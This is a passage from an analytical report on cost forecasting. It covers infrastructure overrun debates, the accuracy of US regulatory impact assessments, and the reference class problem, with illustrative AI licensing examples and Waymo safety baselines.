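The National Audit Office also reports how HS2 Ltd, the state company building the line, explains the increase from the 2020 limit to the current target. The company attributes 34% to inflation, 32% to underestimation, 23% to inefficient work and 11% to changes of scope. The audit office did not check these shares. HS2 Ltd defines a change of scope as adding necessary work that the original plan had missed, which many people would also call underestimation.

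Researchers have argued about this kind of classification for years. In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's findings on cost overruns myths. They argued that costs grow mainly because projects are complex and their scope changes, and that Flyvbjerg had no evidence of delusion or deceit. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that planners know scope changes, bad ground and bad weather happen, and that researchers need to explain why planners repeatedly allow too little for them.

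Flyvbjerg and colleagues mainly argue that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the estimate about equally often, whereas 86% of the transport projects in Flyvbjerg's data overran. A test rejected the hypothesis of balanced errors (p < 0.001). They also cite a 2012 study by Love, in which 55 of 58 Australian projects had overrun.

This argument is strong evidence against pure chance, but it does not quite establish bias. A project can cost three times its estimate but can never cost less than nothing, so overruns can be much larger than savings. A planner who honestly gives the most likely cost will therefore tend to be too low more often than too high. That probably would not produce a figure of 86% by itself, but it could account for part of it.

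The two camps also measure overruns from different starting points. Flyvbjerg uses the budget on which officials decided to build, because he wants to know whether they were well informed. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget when contracts are signed, which comes later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that the later budget is right for judging contractors. They criticise a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which their critics had cited to show that most projects finish close to their announced cost. The institute's researchers had no early cost data for 68% of the projects and assumed that none of these had overrun in the early stages. They had also removed 56 of the largest overruns from a set of 542 projects.

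In an interview with Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, a planner admitted repeatedly lowering cost estimates and raising passenger forecasts to please a local politician who was competing for a federal grant. When the real figures came out, the politician blamed the staff. Flyvbjerg and his co-workers heard similar accounts in interviews more than a decade later. These interviews show that some forecasts are deliberately slanted, but they cannot show how much of the average overrun this causes.

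Cantarelli and colleagues summarise Love and his co-workers' own objections to the theory of bias. Love's group argues that psychologists found optimism in individuals in laboratories, whereas teams estimate the cost of large projects and their members may correct one another. The group also objects that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. In 2022 Love and two colleagues proposed that bias and error both contribute, and Cantarelli and colleagues consider the question far from settled.

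If roads cost 20% more than estimated on average, adding 20% to the estimates corrects the average error, whether the cause is optimism, lying or unforeseen ground conditions. The cause matters once the uplift is in place, because only a sponsor who slants forecasts on purpose has a reason to work around it.

### Whether sponsors can defeat an uplift

Flyvbjerg himself thought in 2006 that the method had little potential where political or financial motives were the main source of error. Kahneman disagreed. In personal communications with Park in 2015, he argued that the outside view reduces deliberate slanting as well as honest optimism because it is based directly on past results, as long as an independent body does the checking.

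Park concludes that the British results support Kahneman's view. They are consistent with it, but Park had no measure of how much slanting there was before or after 2003. The closest thing to a test is the difference between conventional and privately financed projects. Only the conventional projects improved. Park reasons that private investors have little motive to fool themselves, so the rule had little slanting to remove from their projects. Park urges caution about this explanation, which rests on a comparison of 11 projects with eight.

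Kahneman's argument is strongest for forecasts that a project's sponsor cannot influence. If an analyst multiplied the length of a new railway by the cost per mile of past ones, the sponsor's opinion would not affect the forecast. The British method applies an uplift to the sponsor's own estimate, so the sponsor still controls one of the two numbers.

Sponsors could game a mandatory uplift by lowering their initial estimates. Suppose an honest estimate for a project is £100 million, but it will cost £120 million, a 20% overrun that is typical of similar projects. A 20% uplift would make the budget accurate. But a sponsor who believes the funder will refuse anything above £100 million can submit £83 million, which the uplift raises to about £100 million. The project still costs £120 million, so the budget is £20 million short, as it would have been without the uplift.

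The record of overruns does come to reflect the lower estimates, but this doesn't make the budget more accurate. The overrun is 44% of the submitted £83 million, so if every sponsor did the same, the next uplift would be 44%. Sponsors would then submit £69 million, and the overrun would be 73%. The percentage would keep growing while the budget stayed at £100 million.

Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this behaviour, but they do not report how common it is. Park's results for roads are slightly reassuring. If sponsors had been lowering their estimates to make room for the uplift, the overrun measured against the estimate before uplift should have risen well above its usual level. The rough calculation for roads puts it at 20%, the same as in the department's data. However, roads are fairly routine, and a sponsor can more easily hide a low estimate in a new kind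 of project.

If managers spend a generous budget simply because it is there, as Flyvbjerg feared, the project would still count as a success in a study of overruns. For example, a road that could have been built for £105 million would show no overrun if its budget was £115 million and managers spent all of it.

Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that one team make the estimate and another apply the uplift, with independent reviewers checking for slanted figures. On HS2, an outside firm calculated the uplift, but that did not make the underlying £35 billion estimate any more reliable, so reviewers have to examine the estimate as well. Norway has gone further and, since 2000, has required outside consultants to review the cost estimates of large state projects before parliament approves the money. Park lists Norway among the countries that followed Britain in adopting reference class forecasting,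 and Cantarelli and colleagues list it among those that have used the method on individual projects. Neither study measures how Norwegian budgets turned out, so the case for copying Norway rests on the design of its system rather than on these studies.

### The 2025 review of 61 studies

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 journal articles and conference papers published between 2001 and 2025. The team has ties to both sides of the dispute, since Cantarelli co-wrote the 2018 reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, and Jeffrey Pinto has written with Love. They found substantial evidence that the method gets closer to the likely true cost than conventional estimates do, but also enough conflicting results to leave its value open to argument.

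The method does best early in large and risky projects, when there is little detailed information. In the Turkish study, simpler statistical models were more accurate once designs were complete. One comparison of forecasting methods found that the outside view was the most accurate only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Combining it with information about the project itself often improved accuracy further, as one would expect from Kahneman and Tversky's formula, though most studies of such combinations are small.

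Most of the evidence also comes from construction and engineering. An earlier review by Prater and co-workers (2017) found no experimental and statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness in any other field. Cantarelli and colleagues think most of the criticism concerns how organisations use the method, not its basic logic. That is only partly reassuring for a regulator considering a mandate, because a mandate would make organisations use the method. Cantarelli and colleagues also say it is still an open research question whether projects stay within budget after an uplift. The closest evidence on this comes from Park's 39 projects.

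## How well regulators' own impact assessments have predicted

Before adopting a large rule, an agency usually has to publish a regulatory impact assessment (called a regulatory impact analysis in the United States), an official estimate of the rule's costs and benefits. Most of the evidence on how accurate these forecasts were comes from American rules on pollution and workplace safety. Unlike railway planners, agencies have overestimated costs more often than they have underestimated them. They have also tended to overestimate benefits.

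### What an agency has to forecast

The United States made these forecasts compulsory in 1981, when President Reagan ordered federal agencies to assess the benefits and costs of every major new rule. In practice, a major rule is one that affects the economy by $100 million a year or more. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the assessments and can send them back. Its guidelines require the agency to explain the need for the rule, discuss alternatives, estimate the benefits and costs of each, and say why it prefers its own choice (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004, *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*).

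The order covers only executive agencies. Congress can pass a law without any comparable analysis, and the law may settle the main features of a rule before an agency forecasts anything. In 1975, for example, Congress wrote fuel economy standards for cars into statute. A legislature could bypass the forecast in the same way by writing detailed requirements for AI into law.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives a good reason to expect regulators to err differently from railway planners. A ministry and its contractors both want a project to grow, and neither wants public attention on its rising cost. But a regulator and the firms it regulates are usually opponents. If the agency's cost estimate is too low, the firms complain, and the agency often raises it. Firms have much less reason to complain when the estimate is too high.

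### Costs turned out lower, partly because rules did less

Harrington and colleagues looked for rules where an agency forecast the cost and someone, usually an independent researcher, later measured it. They asked more than 50 experts, several of whom remembered detailed evidence that turned out not to exist. They found 25 rules, of which 18 came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and three from other countries. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure was within its stated margin of error or within 25% of it.

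Twelve forecasts of total costs were too high, five were accurate and two, both for fairly small rules, were too low. The evidence on the other six was too weak to judge their accuracy. The paper's abstract gives six underestimates, but that is the count for cost per unit of pollution removed.

Regulators sometimes overestimate the cost of a rule because firms find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. When American officials considered a strict limit on a toxic chemical in beef, they expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers changed their practices after the limit came in, and only three cows had to be destroyed. The EPA's analysts assumed that scrubbers at power stations would remove 80% to 85% of the sulphur dioxide from smoke, but the equipment typically removed about 95%.

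But many rules cost less than predicted because they achieved less than agencies had promised. In an example adapted from Harrington and colleagues, an agency expects 100 factories to cut their daily emissions from 100 units to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per factory.

| | Forecast | Half the factories ignore the rule | Factories emitted only 50 units to begin with | Twice as many factories, emitting 50 units and paying half as much |
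|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Units removed per day | 7,500 | 3,750 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Cost per daily unit removed | $2,667 | $2,667 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

If half the factories ignore the rule, its total cost is half the forecast, and a researcher who looks only at total cost will report a large overestimate. But the public gets only half the forecast benefit, so each unit of benefit costs what the agency predicted. In the last column, the agency overestimated the cost per factory, underestimated the cost per unit and got the total right, so the verdict on its forecast depends on which cost a researcher checks.

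Nine of the 25 forecasts overstated the reduction in pollution or exposure, and four understated it. Steelmakers spent far less than OSHA had expected on protecting workers from coke-oven fumes, mainly because they did not fully comply with the rule. For asbestos, OSHA made mistaken assumptions about how much workers were exposed to. The EPA and OSHA usually overestimated total costs, but they overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it.

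State and foreign agencies overestimated the cost per unit for six of their seven rules, and rules that worked through prices or tradable permits cost less than forecast in seven of eight cases. Economists like to study price and permit rules, so these make up a third of the sample, though they are only a tiny fraction of actual regulation. The 12-to-2 balance therefore probably overstates how often ordinary rules cost less than forecast.

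Some of the errors came from the way agencies work. Harrington and colleagues thought agencies commonly loosened rules in the last days of drafting without updating the cost estimates, though their evidence was anecdotal. Agencies also sometimes estimate the highest plausible cost instead of the average, because they have to show that firms can afford to comply or because the firms supplied the data. Harrington and colleagues suggest that agencies publish a best estimate alongside the legally preferred one.

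All of these figures cover only direct costs, such as equipment and operating expenses. They leave out discouraged investment, slower innovation and managers' time. Economists who modelled the whole American economy put the long-run social cost of regulation 30% to 50% above firms' direct spending. So the record does not show that agencies overestimate the full burden of their rules, including the effects on innovation, which are often the point of dispute over AI.

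### Benefits were overestimated more often than costs

The largest comparison that includes benefits comes from the budget office itself. OMB (2005) collected 47 federal rules, issued between 1975 and 1996, for which somebody had published results afterwards. It used the same 25% margin. The counts from the two studies are:

| | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 25 rules (Harrington and colleagues) | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
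| Pollution or exposure cut, same rules | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Cost, 47 rules (OMB) | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Benefits, same rules | 19 | 2 | 18 | 8 |

In OMB's review, agencies overestimated costs only slightly more often than they underestimated them, but they overestimated benefits much more often. The count of 18 accurate benefit forecasts also overstates the agencies' accuracy. Twelve of them were for pesticide bans, which OMB counted as accurate by definition because a ban removes the product. Without the pesticide rules, agencies overestimated the benefits of 18 rules, underestimated two and got six right.

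The tendency to overestimate benefits is strongest at OSHA, which did so for 11 of its 12 rules whose actual benefits are known. For three of those 11, on power generation, logging and scaffolding, researchers found no benefit. Harrington and Morgenstern note that OSHA has to assume in its assessments that every firm complies, which may account for part of the error. They did not find the same consistent overestimation at the EPA. A single correction for all regulators would therefore be too small for OSHA and could be wrong for others.

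OSHA's forecast for a rule on electrical work overstated both the number of deaths before the rule and the rule's early effect. A 2016 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes Seong and Mendeloff's check of the forecast. OSHA had predicted that the rule would cut deaths by 41%, or 97 a year. Its baseline was 235 deaths a year, partly because it often doubled the official figures to allow for unreported deaths. Seong and Mendeloff put the baseline at 135, so even a 41% cut would have prevented only about 55 deaths a year. Deaths did not fall much until seven years after the rule took effect.

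The Cato article also reports results from a project at Resources for the Future, an American institute specialising in environmental economics. Its researchers compared forecast and actual benefits for 22 regulations or parts of them, and found ten overestimates, six underestimates and six forecasts that were about right. This is a weaker tendency to overestimate than OMB found. The article concludes that agencies inflate benefits and understate costs. The claim about benefits has reasonable support, but the claim about costs conflicts with the two larger comparisons of costs, which both found more overestimates than underestimates.

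Reviewers do not always agree on whether an estimate was too high or too low. Harrington and colleagues thought the EPA had overestimated the cost of banning the weedkiller dinoseb, because the agency later let farmers use a cheaper substitute. OMB thought the EPA had underestimated it, because nobody had counted the crops that farmers lost with the weaker substitute. An agency required to report its own record could choose whichever interpretation suited it.

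### An average ratio above one does not prove bias

Several reviews divide the forecast cost of each rule by its actual cost, average the results, and get a figure well above one. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, explains why this is weak evidence that agencies overestimate costs. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, a forecast of 100 is right on average. The ratio is 2 if the rule costs 50 and 0.67 if it costs 150. The average is 1.33, so an unbiased agency appears to overestimate costs by a third.

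The effect grows quickly as outcomes spread out. If the actual cost is equally likely to be 10 or 190, a forecast of 100 is right on average, but the mean ratio of forecast to actual cost is about 5.3. This is because the ratio can become very large when the actual cost is low but can't fall below zero when it is high.

Dividing the actual cost by the forecast instead solves this problem, since the ratios in Simpson's example become 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1. Infrastructure researchers calculate overruns this way, so the objection does not apply to their figures.

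Simpson also questions the simple count of overestimates and underestimates. An agency often estimates total cost by multiplying the number of affected firms by the cost per firm, and both numbers are uncertain. Their product can occasionally be very large, which raises its average above its typical value. In Simpson's simplest version, each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, and an agency that correctly forecasts the average will overestimate the actual cost about 60% of the time.

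This explanation fits OMB's cost figures well, since 16 of its 28 wrong forecasts were too high. It fits less well with the 25 rules studied by Harrington and colleagues, where 12 of 14 wrong forecasts were too high. If each error had a 60% chance of being an overestimate, at least 12 of 14 would be overestimates about one time in 25. A more skewed distribution would make that more likely, but then some rules should have cost several times their forecast, and no large rule in that sample did. Very rare, extreme overruns could still be missing from such a small sample.

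Simpson proposes a better test, which is to fit a line that predicts actual costs from forecast costs. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should start at zero and have a slope of one. For 18 rules the result was:

actual cost = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast cost

Neither number differs significantly from what an unbiased agency would produce. But with a standard error of 0.084, the slope could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the data fit large overestimates as well as modest underestimates. Eight of the 18 rules were Dutch, and their forecasts were unusually good, totaling 13% more than the actual figure. Only one rule came from the EPA. Simpson, who wrote the original paper at the EPA, warned in the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2014), against treating the result as strong evidence that forecasts are unbiased.

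Individual errors were large, with one rule costing nearly five times its forecast and another about an eleventh of its forecast. Simpson thinks the main problem may be that the forecasts are inaccurate, whether they tend to be too high or too low. Correcting for the average error would do little about that, just as uplifts did little to narrow the spread of British road costs. An agency could at least publish a range based on its past errors, and the range would often be wide enough to change how much weight a minister gave the central estimate.

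### Do assessments change decisions?

*Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) found little evidence that these forecasts have had a large overall effect, but could not rule one out. It examined 95 major US rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had estimated most benefits and costs in money. By the agencies' own figures, 14 of the rules would probably fail a cost-benefit test, with combined costs exceeding benefits by about $2.8 billion a year. The agencies adopted them anyway, in some cases perhaps because the law required it or because important benefits had no monetary estimate.

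Many assessments could not have helped decision-makers much. Of 74 sampled EPA assessments, 69% gave no figure for net benefits (benefits minus costs). European assessments were generally worse. Of 70 that the European Commission completed by June 2005, only 19% gave a best estimate of total costs and 13% gave a best estimate of total benefits. The American assessments had not improved over time. Those from 1990 or earlier contained an average of 30.0 of the 76 items on a checklist, and later ones contained 30.5.

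The limits on lead in petrol are the best example of an assessment that changed policy. The Reagan administration came to office intending to scrap them, but tightened them after EPA economists calculated that the health benefits, mainly from lower blood pressure in adults, far exceeded the cost to refiners. The economists also found that letting refiners save up credits for cutting lead early would reduce the cost by a further $200 million.

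Harrington and Morgenstern describe 12 case studies of EPA rules, including that one. The case-study writers credited every assessment with reducing costs and five with increasing benefits. This is weak evidence about ordinary assessments, because most of the writers had worked on the rules as officials or consultants, and they had picked prominent rules with large budgets for analysis. Several writers complained that the agency had chosen its preferred option before work on the forecast began, which pressured analysts not to deliver bad news.

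A statistical study by Farrow (2000) was less encouraging. It examined 69 health and safety rules that OMB had reviewed, seven of which OMB had rejected. The rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the others, and rules did not become more cost-effective during the review. Seven rejections are too few to support a strong conclusion. The data also cannot show how many bad rules agencies never proposed because they knew somebody would examine the figures. A base-rate requirement would mainly aim to create that deterrent, and researchers have no good measure of it.

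### How seldom anyone checks

OMB's comparison covered 47 rules, a small fraction of the more than 1,100 major rules it had reviewed since 1980. Even 47 may be an overcount, because Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, searched for retrospective economic analyses of federal rules and accepted analyses of only five rules, all from the road-safety agency.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) also criticizes the earlier tallies. Thirteen of the 18 EPA rules in OMB's comparison came from a single unpublished study, and only five of the 18 were economically significant. Several reviews also reused the same rules, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Fraas and colleagues therefore started again with 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA rules. Only a few of those studies provided any evidence on a rule's total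 cost.

Information on how firms had complied was more often available. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms used substantially different methods from the ones the EPA had expected. This matters for AI because officials would have to guess how developers will comply with a rule that nobody has yet tried to follow. A cost estimate based on one kind of test or audit would probably cover something many companies end up not doing.

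Every president since Carter has told agencies to review their existing rules, but agencies rarely measure the benefits and costs again when they do. They have little to gain, since a good result shows only that they did their job and a bad one is embarrassing. The data are also hard to get, because companies treat their costs as confidential and often cannot separate them from other spending. Analysts still argue about how much of the cost of electronic fuel injection in cars to attribute to clean-air rules, because carmakers might have adopted it anyway. A company that improves its testing of an AI model will have the same trouble deciding how much of the cost to attribute to regulation.

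The EPA published a report with four case studies of its own forecasts. According to the report's summary page (EPA 2014), the evidence was insufficient for broad conclusions about how the agency estimates costs. Fraas and colleagues, two of whom work at the EPA, want agencies to plan how they will later check a rule's forecasts when they adopt the rule, including which outcomes to measure and what data to collect. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2019 would have required this for significant rules.

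### Industry's forecasts need a record too

Companies have usually done worse than regulators at forecasting the cost of regulation. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges of 12 environmental and workplace rules, based mainly on industry estimates. All 12 estimates were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. Some of those later figures were themselves forecasts, as Harrington and colleagues noted of a related paper, so the exact multiples are doubtful, but industry probably did overestimate. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide in 1990, industry estimates of the cost went as high as $1,500 a ton. By early 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150.

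Firms also warn that they cannot comply with a rule or will have to close. When OSHA set a strict limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, the industry said that complying was not technically feasible. Within a year of the final rule, manufacturers had a process that met the limit at a tiny fraction of the predicted cost. In Sweden, companies threatened to close plants if the government banned chlorinated solvents, and virtually none did. But plants responsible for a third of output got exemptions, so the ban did not fully test the warning.

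These stories can be taken too far. The technology that OSHA hoped for in coke ovens never arrived, and the industry had to get relief from the rule. Harrington and colleagues also note that protests often delay a rule, and firms use the delay to find cheaper methods. Had the rule taken effect at once, it might have cost nearly what the firms first said, so an industry forecast that looks wrong later may have been roughly right when the company made it.

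A company that expects to gain from a rule has reason to play down its cost rather than exaggerate it. The chemical company DuPont, for example, owned patents on promising substitutes for the gases that damage the ozone layer, and it may have seen a phase-out of those gases as a chance to win customers. Large AI developers could be in the same position if a licensing requirement would burden their smaller rivals more. A record of how accurate industry's cost estimates have been would therefore be more useful if it separated companies that opposed a rule from companies that supported it.

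The closest reference class for an official forecast is usually the same agency's earlier forecasts, broken down into the number of firms affected, the share that complied, the cost per firm and the effect achieved. OSHA could have assembled such a record from the rules in OMB's comparison, and the record would have given it reason to cut its benefit estimates. Most agencies could not assemble one today. An agency new to AI would have to use another regulator's record, and the contrast between OSHA and the EPA suggests that its choice of regulator could determine how it adjusts its estimates.

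## Choosing the comparison class

An agency that uses OSHA's record to adjust its forecasts will adjust them differently from one that uses the EPA's. Anyone who uses a base rate must make a similar choice, because every case belongs to many reference classes, each with its own record. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It matters to regulators because whoever chooses the class can often determine the answer.

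### One system, three base rates

Suppose a company wants a licence to sell an AI system that advises nurses on which emergency patients to treat first. The system is built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate its own. The regulator wants to know how likely it is that a safety fault will force the system off the market within five years. Three records are relevant, all with invented numbers. The last column gives the range of underlying rates consistent with each record at the 95% level.

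| Reference class | Past cases | Withdrawn | Base rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices | 400 | 32 | 8% | 5% to 11% |
| Tools for sorting emergency patients, with or without AI | 40 | 12 | 30% | 17% to 47% |
| Health products built on language models | 12 | 6 | 50% | 21% to 79% |

If the regulator refuses any system with more than a 20% chance of withdrawal, the company gets a licence under the 8% rate and is refused one under the other two. All three rates are calculated correctly, and the system belongs to all three classes.

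Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give an exact definition. The problem arises for a case when it belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome F is more common in one than in the other:

P(F | S₁) ≠ P(F | S₂)

Enough data will give both rates accurately. But nobody can measure the chance of F for the single case, which will either be withdrawn or not. More records would narrow the ranges in the table without helping the regulator choose which row to use.

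A comparison class defined by everything known about the system has only one member and no record. Using wider classes brings back conflicting base rates. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, repeats an old puzzle about Jones, who is both a Texan and a philosopher. If 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has counted Texan philosophers, how likely is Jones to be a millionaire? Franklin, a mathematician, calls the problem unsolved.

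### Size against similarity

Flyvbjerg's two requirements for a class, enough cases and a close match, often conflict. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar. They also studied 52 projects and found, according to Cantarelli and colleagues, that matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate. But each extra property shrank the classes and made the results less reliable.

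A simple formula shows when narrowing pays off. Suppose the broad class's average differs by *m* points from the true average for projects like the new one, individual overruns have a standard deviation of *s* points, and the class has *n* projects. The typical error in the estimated average is then:

√(m² + s²/n)

If the spread is 40 points, about what Park found for British projects, and the average of a broad class of 400 projects is 15 points off, that class has a typical error of about 15 points, nearly all of it from the poor match. A perfectly matched class of four projects has a typical error of 20 points, so the broad class is better. With 16 matched projects, the error falls to 10 points and the narrow class is better. The two classes have equal errors when the narrow one has about seven projects.

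But the regulator doesn't know that the mismatch is 15 points. It can only estimate the mismatch by comparing the broad average with the narrow one, and that comparison is also unreliable when there are only a handful of narrow cases. Minimum sizes are therefore partly a matter of judgment. With the same spread, the 20 projects that Oxford Global Projects requires would still leave an error of about nine points.

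### Official classes

A regulator can choose the comparison classes itself, so that claimants can't pick whichever class gives them a favourable base rate. British transport planners work this way, and the 2020 update for the Department for Transport shows how much judgement the choice takes. The department's consultants tested whether to split or merge classes. They kept bridges and tunnels together because the two had similar overruns (p = 0.40). Longer projects overran more, by about 13% for a three-year project and 30% for a ten-year one, but the consultants didn't split classes by length because this trend was no longer significant once they allowed for the type of project.

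The evidence on British roads was less consistent. One test found no significant difference from foreign roads in cost overruns (p = 0.08), but three others found a clear one. The consultants recommended a separate class of 202 British projects. Using it lowers the P80 uplift from 47% to 37%, or by £10 million on a £100 million road.

For rail benefits, by contrast, they recommended the worldwide figure until more data came in. British lines fell 10% short of their forecast benefits on average, compared with 25% worldwide, but there were only 14 British lines and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The recommendation is sensible, but a test with so few British lines will miss many real differences, so its result is a weak reason for treating British and foreign railways as alike.

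Worldwide figures are hardest to defend for IT projects. The 171 British IT projects, far more than the minimum, went over budget by 9% on average, yet the department's guidance uses the worldwide figure of 42%. The consultants' published tests comparing British and foreign projects cover only transport. A supplier could reasonably argue for 9%, but a sceptic could answer that the British IT projects with schedule data finished 78% late on average, compared with 28% worldwide. Even an imperfect official class would be useful because it would prevent that argument from recurring with every application, but if the class is wrong, the same mistake affects every applicant.

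### Measuring similarity

Several researchers have tried to replace the official's judgement with a formula. Cantarelli and colleagues describe Zarghami's (2023) measure of how closely past projects match a new one in cost, duration and scope, which analysts can use to drop outliers. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) kept the whole class but gave more weight to the most similar cases, and in their experiments this method predicted better than regression models. But the weights came from expert judgement, so the inside view can still influence the forecast. Garbuio and Gheno (2023) grouped projects on several variables, using synthetic data.

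These methods still depend on which features somebody decides to compare. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026) summarizes its author's regrouping of American mass transit projects. Instead of using the usual labels, such as light rail and metro, the researcher had a clustering program sort the projects by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and rolling stock, without data on costs or schedules. The new groups had different spreads of overruns, so they required different uplifts and contingencies. The summary gives no figures, so the changes may have been small, but a planner who used the new groups would have reached a different budget with the same data and the same percentile.

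Franklin proposes defining the comparison class by the features that help predict the outcome. For a house's price, the number of bathrooms is relevant but the street number isn't. The ideal class contains every case that shares all the relevant features with the new one. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, and Franklin adds that irrelevant features shouldn't be used to narrow it.

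This works well for houses, because the same details are recorded for thousands of sales. For the nurses' system, the relevant features might include how often nurses overrule its advice, or whether the company changes the underlying model after approval. If nobody recorded these for earlier products, no formula can show whether they matter.

### Reporting several classes

A forecaster could also use several comparison classes instead of choosing one. The essay *Multitudinous outside views*, by an experienced forecaster, gives the example of predicting how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. A forecaster could use the life expectancy of North Korean men, which was 68, or the ages at which Kim's brother, father and grandfather died, which were 46, 70 and 82. Another possible class is dictators of small nuclear powers who had seen what happened to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi after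 he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. The essay concludes that good forecasters consult several models.

Using several classes is most useful when they all lead to the same decision. If the regulator's limit for the nurses' system were 60%, all three base rates would fall below it, and the choice of class wouldn't matter. With a limit of 20%, the classes lead to different decisions, and so do different ways of combining them. The plain average of the three rates is 29%, so the regulator would refuse the system. Pooling all the cases gives 50 withdrawals out of 452, or 11%, so the regulator would approve it. Franklin thinks any combination is unreliable when estimates conflict this much. Reporting all three rates still helps, because a minister who sees only the 8% won't know that the answer is in dispute.

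### How courts have handled the choice

Courts have argued over reference classes for decades. In the best-known case, officers at John F. Kennedy airport in New York arrested Charles Shonubi in December 1991, after he had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. As Colyvan, Regan and Ferson recount in *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class*, there was considerable evidence that he had made at least seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount of heroin he had carried.

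The trial judge first multiplied the 427.4 grams from Shonubi's one known trip by eight trips to get about 3.4 kilograms, and imposed 151 months in prison. In effect, the comparison class had one member. After an appeal court rejected this, the judge turned to records of 117 other Nigerians caught swallowing heroin, estimated the total at one to three kilograms, and imposed the same sentence. The larger class gave firmer statistics, but they described other people. Critics asked why the judge had chosen Nigerian smugglers rather than, for example, toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, since Shonubi worked as one. Franklin answers that smuggling heroin from Nigeria is plainly relevant to the quantity and collecting tolls isn't.

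In its 1997 ruling, *United States v. Shonubi*, the Second Circuit rejected the second estimate too, finding that the record lacked the "specific evidence" needed to punish Shonubi for more than the 427.4 grams. The trial judge then sentenced him to 97 months, the lowest term in the new range, in the final *United States v. Shonubi*. The appeal judges objected to punishing one man on the record of others, and did not propose a better class. A licence decision punishes nobody for past acts, so the ruling is a weak argument against base rates in regulation. Courts also value houses from the sale prices of similar ones, with little controversy.

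In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, the lawyer Edward Cheng (2009) proposes a way to choose between rival classes. He imagines a woman who blames a chemical spill for her cancer and has to show that it doubled her risk. She compares herself with women under 50 who have no family history of the disease, while the defendant points out that she smokes and compares her with smokers. A jury's common sense can't settle the choice, since neither side would offer an implausible class. Cheng argues that choosing a class is the same task as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too narrow fits chance patterns in the data, and one that is too broad misses real differences. Statisticians already have criteria that score how well models balance these two errors.

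One of them, the Akaike information criterion, adds a penalty for every quantity that the analyst has to estimate. A lower score is better:

score = 2 × (number of estimated rates) − 2 × ln(likelihood of the data)

Suppose a regulator has records on 100 AI devices, 20 of which were recalled. Eight of the 50 devices that read medical images were recalled, as were 12 of the other 50. One party wants to use a single recall rate of 20%, and the other wants separate rates of 16% and 24%. The regulator can compare these options using the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of rates estimated; a lower score is better. The single rate scores 102.1 and the separate rates score 103.1, so the regulator should keep one class. With ten times as many devices and the same percentages, the scores are 1,002.8 and 994.7, so the regulator should use two classes.

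Cheng concedes that nobody knows how to find the single best class, and claims only that the criteria can show which of two proposals is better. Franklin considers the method respectable but one of several, and says statisticians do not agree on the underlying theory. A more important limit for AI is that the scores compare two ways of dividing the same set of cases. If a developer cites medical devices and a critic cites consumer apps, they are using different data, so the scores cannot show which class is better.

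Unlike a jury, a regulator makes many decisions, and Roth and Tolbert show that this eases the problem. Suppose two methods forecast failures among 1,000 approved products and agree on all but 200, where one predicts that 40% will fail and the other 15%. Those 200 products form a new reference class. Once their outcomes are known, at least one method must be wrong about them, and the regulator can correct it. Two methods therefore can't both keep matching the evidence while disagreeing widely about many cases. The chance for any single product stays uncertain, and the approach needs hundreds of outcomes. The 950 AI devices the FDA has cleared might supply enough, but the few frontier models released each year would not.

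### Waymo and the human drivers

Driverless cars are the AI application best suited to base-rate comparison, because injury crashes are common enough to count and human drivers have a long record. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, through June 2026. The human baseline depends on the choice of drivers, roads and crash reports. The table shows how much other choices would change the result. The second and last rows are calculations from Waymo's figures.

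| Human comparison | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas, as published | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| San Francisco only | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Phoenix only | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles only | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| If half of human crashes were left out | 1.89 | 0.67 | 64% |

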